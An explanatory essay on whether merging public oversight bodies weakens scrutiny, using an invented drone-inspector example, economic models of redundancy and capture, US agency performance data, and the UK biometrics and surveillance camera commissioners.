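# Does scrutiny weaken when technology oversight bodies are merged?

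## What are oversight bodies, and what changes when they are merged?

An oversight body is a public body that checks whether others, such as companies, police forces or ministries, follow rules or standards. Auditors, ombudsmen and information commissioners watch the state, while financial, telecoms and energy regulators each watch an industry. *Independent oversight institutions and regulatory agencies, and their relationship to parliament* (De Vrieze, 2019) defined the two groups separately, but up to 80% of the indicators it proposed for judging them were similar, which is a fair reason to discuss them together. Scrutiny means looking for faults, reporting them and getting them corrected. A body's mandate is the set of duties that law or government gives it, and a merger replaces two or more bodies with one that takes over their duties.

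Governments often reorganise such bodies. In the UK, two thirds of the arm's-length bodies of 2010 (organisations that do public work at some distance from ministers) had gone by 2023, though officials had only relabelled some of them, according to *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023), a study for the think tank Institute for Government. A new review began in 2025. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office had counted 16 closures and mergers, according to *Government should merge more small public bodies, report urges* (Markson, 2026). The Cabinet Office's list of decisions included a plan to move the Payment Systems Regulator into the Financial Conduct Authority.

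Ministers tend to present one body as simpler and stronger than several, while critics say merging weakens scrutiny. The dispute also matters for AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. Governments must decide whether to keep these institutes separate or merge them into larger bodies.

### From access to remedy

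In an invented country, the police fly drones, and a Drone Inspector with a staff of eight checks that they do so lawfully. She first needs access, meaning a right, or at least permission, to see flight logs and footage and to question pilots. Without it, she knows only what the police choose to tell her. She then inspects by picking 200 flights out of several thousand and comparing the reason logged for each with what the camera filmed.

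An inspector needs knowledge of the field to find faults. If a drone log gives "missing person" as the reason for a flight, a general auditor sees nothing wrong, but somebody who has read a thousand flight paths notices that the drone circled a protest for forty minutes. The inspector then reports the fault to the police chief, the minister, parliament or the public, depending on what the law governing her office allows. Finally, she has to secure a remedy, by order or fine if she has those powers and otherwise by persuasion and publicity, and check later whether anything changed.

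In February 2012, for example, John Vine, the UK's independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, reported that border staff at Heathrow had let in some foreign students without the necessary clearance. The home secretary, Theresa May, sought to remedy the problem the following month by taking the border force out of the UK Border Agency.

Many oversight bodies also do casework, which means deciding individual cases, such as whether the police may keep a suspect's phone records for another year. This work is useful, but a body can do a lot of it without carrying out any inspections.

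### Who pays, and who can apply pressure

Oversight bodies usually get their money from a sponsor department (a ministry that often appoints the body's head) or from fees and levies on the firms they regulate. The UK has about 90 regulators and uses both methods. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee concluded in *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024) that dependence on government money inevitably affects a regulator's operational independence, and that the power to raise levies gives it more autonomy. The committee also said regulators answer to their sponsor department, Parliament and its committees, the public-spending auditors, the firms they regulate, and consumers.

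Oversight bodies that look alike can differ in how much they depend on government. A parliamentary commission sets the budget of the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, so ministers cannot use funding to put pressure on it. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints about government, has to negotiate a grant with the Treasury, as De Vrieze notes. In Canada, the Auditor General reports to the House of Commons, typically serves a fixed term and can be removed only on conditions set in statute, according to SGI's *Independent Supervisory Bodies* (2024).

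The OECD's *Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* defines independence as freedom from undue influence by politicians and the regulated industry. (The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies.) The indicators cover a regulator's relations with the executive, its staff and its budget, all of which can be used to put pressure on it without giving an order. More than a quarter of regulators in one OECD survey needed the executive's approval before hiring. Another OECD study found that most budgets run for a single year and that multi-year funding would better protect regulators against politically motivated changes. Income from fines varies from year to year, and people may suspect a regulator that relies on it of seeking out fines to pay its bills.

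A merger can change all of this, even if every inspector keeps the same job. The merged body may have a new sponsor department, a new source of income and a head appointed by someone different.

### Four changes that share one name

People use "consolidation" for at least four different things. To see how they differ, suppose the invented country has a second watchdog, a Location Data Inspector, who checks how the police obtain phone location records and also decides individual requests to keep them. Suppose too that the Drone Inspector, though no statute requires it, advises police forces that call her before they buy equipment and holds public meetings in towns where drones fly.

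In a full merger, parliament closes both offices and creates a Police Technology Inspectorate with all their statutory duties. The drone inspections continue because the new law lists them. The law doesn't list the advice line or the town meetings, so the new head decides whether to keep them.

A joint appointment is one person holding two offices that remain separate in law. Here the minister gives the Location Data Inspector the Drone Inspector's post as well. Both offices keep all their legal duties, and parliament may not have to vote. But each office now gets only about half of a senior person's time, and the drone office loses any expertise the new holder lacks.

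Absorption is the transfer of some or all of a small body's duties to a larger existing one. Suppose the national privacy regulator, which has 900 staff, absorbs the eight-person drone team. The team used to be a whole organisation, but it now makes up less than 1% of the regulator's staff, and its leader is three levels below the head. This is an example of expertise dilution, which is a fall in the share or seniority of staff who know one field well after that field joins a wider body. It can happen even if nobody leaves.

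In the last form, a body is abolished and only some of its duties pass to another. Parliament closes the Drone Inspector's office, hands its inspections to the general police inspectorate, and lets its advice, meetings and annual drone report lapse.

Something similar happened with the General Teaching Council for England, which advised on teaching, kept a register of teachers and regulated the profession until the government closed it in 2012. A new agency took over the regulation, but Dalton and colleagues record that the advisory and research work largely stopped. Such work goes first because the officials who draft a transfer search the statutes for duties that someone must perform, and a phone line that police officers find helpful isn't among them. The OECD's *Key points of the Roundtables on Changes in Institutional Design* (2016), which summarise discussions among competition authorities,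 also distinguish obligatory tasks from those that are discretionary "but nevertheless important".

A duty can also move to a new body but lose something it depended on. When the government broke up the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of English councils, its research on value for money in local government moved to the NAO. The NAO was a sensible choice because it already did a lot of research, but the work lost its link to the commission's own local audits, which had provided evidence for it.

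### The case for merging and the standard worries

Ministers most readily cite simplicity as the reason for a merger. Anna Turley, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in September 2025 that a "single, more powerful" regulator would replace Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Firms often want a single office too, so that they don't have to supply the same information twice.

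Closing gaps is a better argument for merging, at least for technology. If the invented country's police buy a drone that can also track phones, each inspector may reasonably think the other is responsible for it. Another argument is consistency, because if both inspectors claim the drone, they may give opposite answers. The OECD described that risk in 2022 for competition authorities and sector regulators whose mandates overlap.

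Mergers are also meant to save money. In April 2026, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee argued in *Consider merging small govt bodies to achieve better value for taxpayer money* that larger organisations bring economies of scale, and that small, low-risk bodies spend too much effort producing the same annual reports as large ones. The Institute for Government is sceptical about the savings, because earlier British purges greatly reduced the number of bodies without cutting staff numbers or costs. The committee also expected mergers to improve resilience and internal expertise, which is roughly the opposite of the worry about dilution, though both can be right. A body with eight staff loses an eighth of its knowledge when one person resigns, and larger bodies can offer specialists a career.

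Sometimes a small body's own leaders want it merged into a larger one. The Hearing Aid Council regulated hearing-aid sellers on £1.3 million a year. Its leaders thought its powers were too outdated to protect hearing-aid users well, so they campaigned for a larger health regulator to take over, which it did in 2010.

The most common worry about mergers is that some duties will be neglected. When competition authorities merged with consumer protection bodies, some staff expected big competition cases to crowd out other work, and others expected popular consumer cases to do so. The OECD reports that such imbalances generally did not appear. This is evidence against the worry, but it comes from the agencies themselves, which are unlikely to admit neglecting half their mandate. One jurisdiction also said that separating the two functions had sharpened its competition work.

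The UK Border Agency, created by a merger in 2008, is a clearer example of lost expertise. During the border crises of 2012 and 2013, managers moved many of its customs specialists to immigration desks, and many lost their skills or left. The merger doesn't account for the whole loss, since it didn't cause the crises and the agency was itself being abolished at the time. But a separate customs service would have had no immigration desks to move people to.

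A related fear is that a merger will make budget cuts harder to see. Anyone who reads the accounts of a separate drone inspectorate can see a cut to its budget. Inside a merged body of 900 staff, the same cut is an internal decision, unless parliament has ring-fenced the inspectorate's budget, meaning that the body may spend the money only on that function.

The remaining worry is that a merger makes political pressure easier, because a minister who dislikes scrutiny has to influence one head instead of several. But one well-known head with a large staff may be harder to pressure than three obscure ones. Patrick Diamond and Vijay Luthra argued in Civil Service World's *Lost in the frenzy to slash costs* that governments had good reasons to create separate bodies: independence from ministers, specialist expertise, continuity between governments, and a buffer against short-term politics. They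 accept consolidation where it makes sense, but complain that the current British programme treats it only as a matter of efficiency. BBC News' *Ministers to review hundreds of public bodies* reported that more ministerial control is also one of the programme's stated aims. That may be harmless for a body that builds broadband, but it gives ministers more say over a body that inspects their ministries.

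### Five yardsticks, and how each one misleads

One can judge whether scrutiny has weakened by looking at a body's resources, activity and independence, the faults it finds, and those that others then correct.

Resources are the easiest to count. They include money, staff, and how many of the staff know the field. They show what a body could do, but not what its staff gave their attention to. One interviewee told Dalton and colleagues that when the UK government closed Public Health England, a health agency, during the pandemic, senior managers spent about 20% of their working hours through some of the worst months managing the closure.

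Activity means inspections, investigations, guidance and reports. Suppose the two invented inspectors together carried out 240 inspections a year, 200 of phone data and 40 of drone units. The merged inspectorate carries out 300, but 82 of them are for a new duty from parliament to inspect facial recognition. Total inspections have risen by a quarter, while those under the old duties have fallen from 240 to 218. Phone data inspections have fallen to 190, and drone inspections have fallen by nearly a third, to 28. Counting activity also changes behaviour, since a body that wants a high number can choose short, easy visits. The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee warned of such perverse incentives and preferred measures of outcomes to measures of process.

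The number of faults found is the yardstick that people misread most. Roughly,

faults found = files checked × share of files with a fault × chance that the inspector notices.

If the Drone Inspector checks 200 flights, 20% of them break the rules and she notices three quarters of those, she finds 30 faults. The next year her successor also checks 200 flights but finds only 20 faults. Perhaps the police behaved better and only about 13% of flights broke the rules, or perhaps they behaved the same and the successor, who is new to drones, noticed only half the faults. The published figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a minister will prefer the first. An independent team could find out by re-checking a random sample of the same flights.

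The share of recommendations adopted is an unreliable measure of scrutiny, even though correcting faults sounds closest to what people want from it, because an inspector can raise that share by asking for less. An inspector who makes 20 mild recommendations and sees the police adopt 19 has a 95% success rate. One who makes 50 awkward recommendations and sees 30 adopted has a 60% rate, but may well have achieved more. A government can also act on reports without correcting the faults. After Vine's reports, Theresa May split the Border Agency and then abolished it in 2013, but a year later the National Audit Office still found low morale and limited use of technology in the border force.

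The usual measure of independence covers mostly formal arrangements. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* gives regulators of utilities and transport an average score of 4.14 out of 6 for 2023, compared with 4.11 for 2018, a period in which their mandates widened. The measure includes how leaders are appointed, and independent panels help to nominate them at only 46% of regulators. It is a weaker guide to whether a leader would refuse a minister's request. Competition officials distinguish independence in law (*de jure*) from independence in fact (*de facto*). The two can differ in either direction, since some authorities inside a ministry work without interference. Even a fully independent inspector also needs staff to find problems.

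The measures are more useful together. If a merged body keeps its drone specialists and still checks 200 flights, and an outside re-check finds few missed faults, then a fall in the number of faults found is probably good news.

### What would the separate bodies have done?

The effect of a merger is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the bodies had stayed separate. Economists call the second outcome the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, so even perfect figures for the merged body would not be enough to measure the merger's effect. Reviews of past regulation face the same difficulty. *Retrospective analysis of US federal environmental regulation* describes constructing a credible counterfactual as the most demanding part of looking back at what a rule achieved.

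The effects of a merger are hard to isolate because other changes usually happen at the same time. The British government merged Jobcentre Plus, its employment service, into its parent ministry in 2011, as part of a plan to cut the ministry's central costs by 40% over three years. Staff engagement in the ministry then rose from 44% in 2011 to 60% in 2017. Dalton and colleagues call the merger one factor in the rise, and acknowledge that the cuts might have been possible without it. The same problem arises when a merger of oversight bodies also brings new powers, new duties or a different budget.

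Timing can also make a merger look better or worse than it was. Ministers often reorganise a body just after a scandal, when its performance is unusually bad. Performance would probably recover somewhat even without a merger, but people will credit the merger. Governments also merge bodies whose budgets they have been cutting for years, and people then blame the merger for a decline that was already under way.

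A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline of several years of figures from before the merger, the same duties counted on both sides of the comparison, as in the drone example, and a similar body that was not merged. Suppose a neighbouring country kept its separate drone inspector, and inspections there fell from 40 to 34 a year while the merged body's fell from 40 to 28. The merged body's inspections fell by 12 and the separate inspector's by 6, so the best estimate of the merger's effect is a loss of 6 inspections a year. This holds only if inspections in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the merger. If the first country also cut the inspectors' budget, the 6 includes the effects of both the merger and the cut, and separating them takes more evidence.

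Hardly any real merger comes with all of this. The National Audit Office (NAO)'s *Reorganising central government* (2010) found that Whitehall had no standard approach to business cases setting out a reorganisation's expected costs and benefits, and in 2023 there was still no general requirement to write one before abolishing a body. The merger of five bodies into Ofcom, the communications regulator, in 2003 is one of the best-studied in Britain. According to Public Finance's *Ofcom shows how mergers should work* (2006), the NAO concluded that the merger had brought many of the expected benefits, but criticised the lack of measures at the start for judging whether it had worked.

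Without a baseline, much of the evidence is testimony from the people involved, who have a stake in the answer. Heads of threatened bodies tend to predict disaster. One former special adviser, who watched many of them plead their case after 2010, told Dalton and colleagues to discount these warnings because the government had abolished most of the bodies and hardly anyone was asking for them back. But he had helped to abolish them, and the lack of demand is weak evidence because people don't complain about faults that no inspector has found.

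## Why might one body with a wide mandate scrutinise less, or more, than several narrow ones?

Economists and political scientists have argued over this question since at least the 1960s. They rarely have the baseline data needed to settle it, so they have mostly used models. Simple arithmetic shows what they disagree about.

Suppose police in the invented country commit 100 faults a year with drones and phone data. Twenty involve drones that track phones, which fall outside both inspectors' mandates because each statute leaves such drones to the other office. For simplicity, the other 80 fall within both mandates, and each inspector catches half of them. If the two work independently, they both miss a given fault with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so together they miss 20 of the 80 and catch 60.

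Now parliament merges them and closes the gap in the law, so the merged inspectorate covers all 100 faults. It must catch 60% of them to match the level of scrutiny before the merger. If it catches 65%, scrutiny is slightly stronger, but if specialists leave and the rate drops to 50%, scrutiny is weaker even though every fault is now covered.

The figure of 60 for the separate bodies depends heavily on the word "independently". Two inspectors who trained at the same college and read the same logs with the same software will tend to overlook the same things. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses: 0 if one inspector's misses tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. Then

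faults caught by the pair = 60 − 20ρ.

At ρ = 0.5, the pair catches 50, no more than the merged body that lost its specialists. At ρ = 1, the second inspector adds nothing and the pair catches 40.

Instead of merging the two offices, Parliament could give one of them the 20 faults that neither covers, which would catch 10 more and bring the total to 70. Since rewriting a mandate can close a gap, a gap is a reason to merge only if nobody can write two mandates without leaving gaps. That is at least plausible for technology that changes faster than statutes do.

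### Second checks, and who relies on them

Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) is the classic defence of duplication in government. Landau began with a flight he had taken on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot used other features of the plane to land safely, and Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He argued that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). Jean-Jacques Laffont, in *Multiregulation and Development*, suggested that human fallibility may explain why the United States has the seemingly wasteful arrangement of letting the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private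 parties all contest the same company merger.

Landau's argument holds only if the checks fail separately, which is the point about ρ, and each inspector works as hard as she would alone. Ting (2003) noted in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* that earlier formal work took the agencies' behaviour as given, and built a model in which they choose their own effort and policies. This introduces a collective action problem, because an inspector who knows that a colleague will read the same flight logs has a reason to skim them. If both skim, and each one's catch rate falls from 50% to 35%, the pair catches about 46 of the 100 faults, fewer than either version of the merged body. Ting still found duplication useful, mainly where the agencies' own aims differ from those of the politician who gives them the task.

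Second checks cost the inspected something too. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied public-private partnerships in China and found that more redundancy among government bodies meant higher compliance costs for contractors. Police officers who spend a day answering the second inspector's questions have lost a day as well, and whether that is a fair price depends on how many of the 60 faults the first inspector would have found alone. (In the independent case it is 40.)

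### Where the hours go

Even if a merged body keeps every specialist, its managers may give them different work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed a worker who has several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Because the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding measured output draws effort away from unmeasured work, so the employer may do better with weak rewards for every task. They recommended putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another.

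Merging oversight bodies can weaken scrutiny of work whose results are hard to count. The Police Technology Inspectorate, for example, decides requests to keep phone records and also inspects drone flights. Each decision takes two hours, and the ministry counts decisions. Inspectors who spend an hour on flight logs usually find nothing that an outsider would notice, but occasionally they find a drone that circled a protest. A head who expects a budget review can move 500 hours from logs to requests and report 250 more decisions, while any faults missed as a result go unreported.

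*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, describes "goal displacement", in which an agency concentrates on what is easy to achieve or measure and loses sight of its purpose. The US Forest Service may be a mild example. Its duties include protecting wildlife and producing timber, and *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) recounts how it put timber first and reinforced that choice through hiring, training and internal checks. Timber is easier to count than wildlife protection, though political pressure could have produced the same result. Putting timber first also helped rangers scattered over a huge area know what their superiors wanted.

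Separate bodies may have this problem too. The Location Data Inspector handled both casework and inspections before anyone proposed a merger, so her time could already shift from inspections to casework. The multitask argument therefore applies mainly to mergers that bring countable casework into an office that previously only inspected. It applies less where the sponsor department sets no casework targets, or where parliament ring-fences the inspection budget.

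Concern for their reputation gives officials another reason to work hard, and a wide mandate can weaken it. In *The economics of career concerns, part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) assumed that officials work hard partly because good results persuade politicians and future employers that they are able. Outsiders can interpret an agency's results fairly easily when it has one mission, but when it has five, they can't tell whether a poor result on one reflects a lack of talent, bad luck or a decision to work on the other four. Extra effort then does less for an official's reputation, so she makes less of it. The problem is worse with what the three economists call fuzzy missions, where outsiders don't know which aims the agency is pursuing.

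The Drone Inspector has a clear mission, so if newspapers report a string of unlawful flights in a year when she found none, the failure is clearly hers. The head of the merged inspectorate can reply that it was concentrating on facial recognition that year. Dewatripont and his colleagues also found that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy, which casts doubt on ministers' promises that one body will be stronger than several.

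This argument assumes that people outside government follow the oversight body's work. If only a dozen or so follow an eight-person drone inspectorate, few will notice its failures, and a larger body with a well-known head may face more pressure to perform. The model also favours specialised officials, but a merged body can have those too. If it keeps a named drone team that publishes its own annual report, outsiders can still judge that team. The argument is therefore stronger against blending the staff than against putting them in one organisation.

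### Capture and appointments

Regulators sometimes come to serve the people they regulate, which economists call capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed how splitting a regulator's tasks and information among several regulators can protect against capture, even if none of them is especially honest.

The intuition is roughly that regulators have less to gain from collusion when the evidence is split between them, so it takes less to keep them honest. A regulator who finds a fault may offer to keep quiet in return for a favour, such as a job later on. If he has all the evidence, he knows what his silence is worth to the firm and can ask for nearly that much. If two regulators hold half the evidence each, neither knows what the other has seen. To be sure that the firm accepts, each has to ask for a favour that even a firm with little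 to hide would grant. The result assumes that regulators make these safe offers rather than gamble on a bigger favour.

Separation can also fail to improve scrutiny. If only one of the two inspectors sees the flight logs, a police force can hide an unlawful flight as long as that inspector stays silent. The argument for separation is strongest where the same misconduct leaves traces in both bodies' evidence.

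Bodies that inspect the state are probably more likely to go easy on it because of a sympathetic appointment than because of a bribe. In 1981 Ronald Reagan made Michael Connolly, who favoured industry, general counsel of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination. According to Carrigan and Poole, the commission's litigation fell almost immediately, despite a culture strongly opposed to his views, and rose just as abruptly when he left. A minister would need two such appointments to weaken two separate inspectorates.

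### What one body can do that two cannot

A body with a wide mandate may notice a fault that is visible only when two kinds of evidence are compared. Suppose a phone log shows that police located a journalist at three o'clock, and a drone log shows a training flight over the same street five minutes later. Neither entry looks odd on its own. Two separate inspectors could find the connection by exchanging files, but each would need to know what to ask for, and the law might forbid the exchange.

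Supporters of the US Federal Reserve, which both sets monetary policy and supervises banks, made a version of this argument to Congress in 2010. According to Carrigan, they claimed that close contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve useful data for setting policy and for deciding when to lend in an emergency. Critics answered that combining the two roles could tempt it to set policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory mistakes.

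Two teams with the same employer don't automatically share information. Carrigan and Poole list several barriers between teams inside one agency: different offices, different professional backgrounds, and computer systems that don't connect. Managers sometimes keep these barriers on purpose to stop competing duties from interfering with each other. But the barriers also block the exchange of information that justified the merger, so a merged body may have to choose between protecting a specialist team and getting much benefit from it.

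A merged body may scrutinise more because it can employ specialists that smaller bodies would not. Suppose drone inspections need a quarter of a radio engineer's time and phone inspections need half. Two separate offices won't hire an engineer, but a merged one probably will. *Issues in the Unification of Financial Sector Supervision* puts economies of scale among the strongest arguments for having one body supervise banks, insurers and securities firms. It also warns that governments may mismanage the change and lose regulatory capacity. Some of the savings are available without a merger. The unsigned *Case Against the Fully Unified Model* cites Ireland and Finland as countries where separate financial agencies could share a building and services while keeping their supervision apart. Sharing works less well for specialist staff, because two inspectors may need the same engineer in the same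 week.

The last advantage of a large body is that it is harder to ignore. A chief constable can leave a letter from an eight-person office unanswered for months, but will be more careful with a body that employs 900 people and can impose fines. This advantage seems real but limited, because the head of the body can take on only so many public disputes a year. A drone fault that would have been a small office's main concern may therefore be low on the large body's list of priorities.

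### A model in which watching closely has a price

In the Stanford working paper *Centralization versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions*, Foarta and Sugaya (2016) ask why a country might choose one structure and later reverse the choice. In their model, a regulator works towards a final outcome, and an oversight authority can stop the work before that outcome is reached. For example, the regulator might be building a case against a police force, and the authority might be the office that can drop the case.

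If the regulator and the authority are in one institution, the authority knows more about how a case is going and can stop a bad one early. But the regulator then puts in less effort, because more of his work goes into cases that the authority may end. In any single period, the government has to trade better information for the authority against harder work by the regulator.

Over several periods, an authority that stops cases also learns less about whether the regulator is capable, because it never sees how those cases would have ended. Suppose capable regulators win 80% of their cases and incapable ones 40%, and the authority initially thinks both types are equally likely. A win raises the probability that the regulator is capable to two in three, and a loss lowers it to one in four. If the authority halts the case, it has only the hint that made it step in. Separation lets more cases run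 to the end, which makes it easier to tell capable regulators from incapable ones.

Governments in the model therefore switch between the two structures. When real governments merge bodies and split them again some years later, each decision could also have been sensible given what ministers knew at the time about the people in charge, which is a kinder explanation than usual.

However, the model describes a regulator merging with its own overseer, while most mergers of oversight bodies join two equals. The model better fits cases where one body absorbs another. When the privacy regulator takes in the eight-person drone team, the team's new superiors can anticipate a difficult investigation and stop it, and they will then never know whether it would have succeeded.

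### Breadth is not the same as conflict

A wide mandate can be broad, with many similar duties, or conflicting, with duties that are hard to fulfil together. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a broad mandate because it regulates pollution of both air and water. The former Immigration and Naturalization Service had a conflicting one because it had to keep illegal immigrants out while helping foreign farm workers come in.

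Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, has done the most relevant statistical work. His 2012 dissertation used ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office applied to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and, for each agency, averaged the part of the rating that measured whether programmes met their goals, weighting programmes by funding. He compared agencies that only regulated, agencies that didn't regulate at all, and agencies that did both. He also used staff surveys from 2006 and 2008 to measure how many employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

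| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average results score (0–100) | Staff clear about goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The mixed agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book gives 32% because it divides the gap by the lower score. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate, so the comparison with all 106 unmixed agencies is more reliable. The gap in that comparison was 9 points. It was 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning, and also 9.5 points when he compared agencies within the same government department.

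Carrigan also found that mixed agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so both kinds did about equally badly. Nor was mixing reliably harmful. He tested six other kinds of programme, such as research and competitive grants, and found a statistically significant penalty for combining them with different work in only one, services that federal employees provide directly. Both findings complicate the explanation that mixed agencies neglect regulation in favour of more popular work.

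Confusion about goals explained only a small part of the gap. Adding the staff survey to the statistical model reduced the penalty for mixing from 9.5 points to 8.2. In a comparison of agencies within departments, adding the survey made no difference.

These numbers are limited evidence about scrutiny. PART measured whether programmes met their stated goals, and a regulator can meet its goals without finding many faults. The Bush administration ran the ratings, and conservative agencies scored higher. A conservative shift roughly as large as the distance between the Labor and Interior departments was associated with 11 more points, which is more than the penalty for mixing. Carrigan controlled for political leaning. Heinrich (2012) found that most of the evidence behind the ratings was internal and qualitative, and that programmes without quantitative evidence got lower results scores. Some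 of the gap in scores may therefore reflect differences in paperwork.

The data also contain no mergers, since they compare different agencies over the same few years rather than one agency before and after a change. Carrigan argued that if politicians break up the worst combinations, those that remain will look better than combinations generally do, so his estimate should be too low. That is fair, but it doesn't account for how the duties came to be combined. If Congress tends to give mixed duties to agencies in difficult fields, those agencies would score badly under any structure.

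Carrigan's later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have conflicting roles, having to support and restrain the same people. Staff in that position were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, which helps to explain the poorer results. On this evidence, merging two inspectorates that both restrain the police should do much less harm than merging an inspectorate with an office that helps the police.

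Separating conflicting duties does not always strengthen scrutiny either. The Minerals Management Service regulated American offshore drilling, but it also sold drilling leases and collected the revenue. After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010, the government divided it into three, and officials blamed its conflicting missions. Yet the service had itself been created by a separation. The interior secretary set it up in 1982, to wide approval, largely because the Geological Survey had struggled to combine collecting royalties with science. Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows that combining competing missions can be the better choice when the tasks behind them need coordination. For example, deciding where to drill and deciding how to drill safely both require knowledge of what is under the seabed.

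A merger that seems only to widen a body's remit can also create conflicting duties. The Drone Inspector and the Location Data Inspector both restrain the police, so a Police Technology Inspectorate that combines them starts with compatible duties. A conflict arises if the minister adds a duty to help forces adopt new equipment. One may arise even without that duty, if the inspectorate approves a force's request to keep a suspect's phone records and its staff later find, on an inspection, that the approval was a mistake.

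## What happened when the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners were combined?

British governments have tried or proposed several ways of consolidating two small bodies that oversee police technology in England and Wales. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 created a Biometrics Commissioner and a Surveillance Camera Commissioner. In 2021 ministers gave both offices to one person. They then proposed that the data protection regulator absorb them, and later drafted a bill to abolish them and keep only their casework. After the bill failed, the offices were vacant for months before a new government filled them. That government now plans to replace them with a larger body.

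The Biometrics Commissioner checks how the police keep and use DNA and fingerprints, and most of the job is casework. If the police arrest somebody for a serious offence and no conviction follows, they may ask the commissioner for permission to keep the person's fingerprints and DNA profile, for example because the alleged victim was a child. The commissioner also reviews national security determinations, in which a chief police officer decides to keep somebody's fingerprints or DNA for up to five years at a time because that person appears to threaten national security. A commissioner who disagrees can order the police to destroy the material.

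The Surveillance Camera Commissioner has no casework and no comparable power. The commissioner promotes a government code of practice on cameras in public places, which police forces and councils must take into account, and advises them on technical standards and what to buy. The commissioner also reports to the home secretary and Parliament.

The two offices share a staff and together cost £0.65 million a year, according to the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025). The same document estimates that a six-person civil service team would cost £0.49 million, or about £82,000 per person. At that rate, the commissioners' whole budget would pay for about eight people if none of it were spent on computers or travel.

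### One person in two offices

Fraser Sampson held both posts from 2021. A sensible argument for combining them was that facial recognition cameras also collect biometric data, and Parliament had not designed either office with such cameras in mind.

But the law didn't change. The Biometrics Commissioner's casework still covered DNA and fingerprints but not faces, and the camera code was still only guidance. Sampson could look at a whole facial recognition system, but he couldn't order a force to switch it off or delete a facial image. William Webster has held both posts since November 2025, and the law still has this gap. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, Webster (2026) asked for a clear legal basis for the facial images police take, keep and load onto watchlists, and said his predecessors had worried about the same thing.

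### The plan to keep only the casework

Later in 2021 the government consulted on moving both offices' duties to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which followed, would instead have sent only the biometric casework to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog for covert surveillance. It would also have abolished both offices and ended the requirement for a camera code. The government argued that the rest of the work didn't need to be replaced because other bodies already duplicated it.

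Pete Fussey and William Webster, two professors who study surveillance, examined that claim in a 67-page report of October 2023 and concluded that "none of these arguments bear robust scrutiny". *Report finds 'worrying vacuum' in surveillance camera plans* (2023) summarises their findings. They accepted that the bill provided for the casework, but found several duties with no planned home:

- reviewing how the police handle DNA samples, DNA profiles and fingerprints
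- keeping the camera code up to date and encouraging people to follow it
- setting technical and governance standards for public bodies' camera systems, including those with facial recognition
- advising on how to buy sound equipment from reliable suppliers
- reporting to the home secretary and Parliament on all of this

Police forces would be able to carry on without most of these, as they would without the invented Drone Inspector's advice line, but a force that has made an application has to wait until it is decided.

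Fussey and Webster argued mainly that the ICO could not simply take over, because data protection law covers only part of the harm that surveillance does. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, told them in an interview that data protection concerns how organisations process data and largely leaves aside whether the purpose is acceptable. Jenny Gilmer, who led on CCTV for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the thing that needs control is people sitting in a room and watching others go about their business, whatever happens to the footage afterwards.

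Data protection law does put some limits on police surveillance. It requires a lawful purpose, and a faulty data protection impact assessment was one of the grounds on which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in 2020. The ICO can also fine a police force, which the camera commissioner never could. But much of the judgment concerned the discretion officers had over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. Sampson pointed out that the court had suggested settling those questions in the camera code, which the bill would have removed. The ICO would therefore have had stronger powers than the camera commissioner, but less to say about when the police should use surveillance at all.

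Sampson's office commissioned the study after discussions with the Home Office, and one of the two people who wrote it now holds the post it defended. Many of the people consulted also worked with the camera code and valued it. One of them, Alex Carmichael of a body that inspects security firms, predicted a return to the "wild west". Such warnings should be treated with some caution, as they come from interested parties, though Sampson was leaving the next day and had no job to protect. The list of duties left with nobody responsible for them is more reliable than the predictions, because anyone could check it against the bill.

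The bill never became law, because Parliament ran out of time before the general election of 2024. But Whitelaw (2026) recorded in *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* that preparations for closing the office still had effects. Police normally destroy DNA samples soon after deriving a profile from them, but may keep some longer if a court might need them. In January 2024 Sampson's successor, Tony Eastaugh, asked the government's forensic databases service to take over monitoring these exceptions, because his office was due to close. The duty returned to the office two years later. The office also left its casework figures for January to March 2024 out of that year's annual report, and the public first saw them in May 2026.

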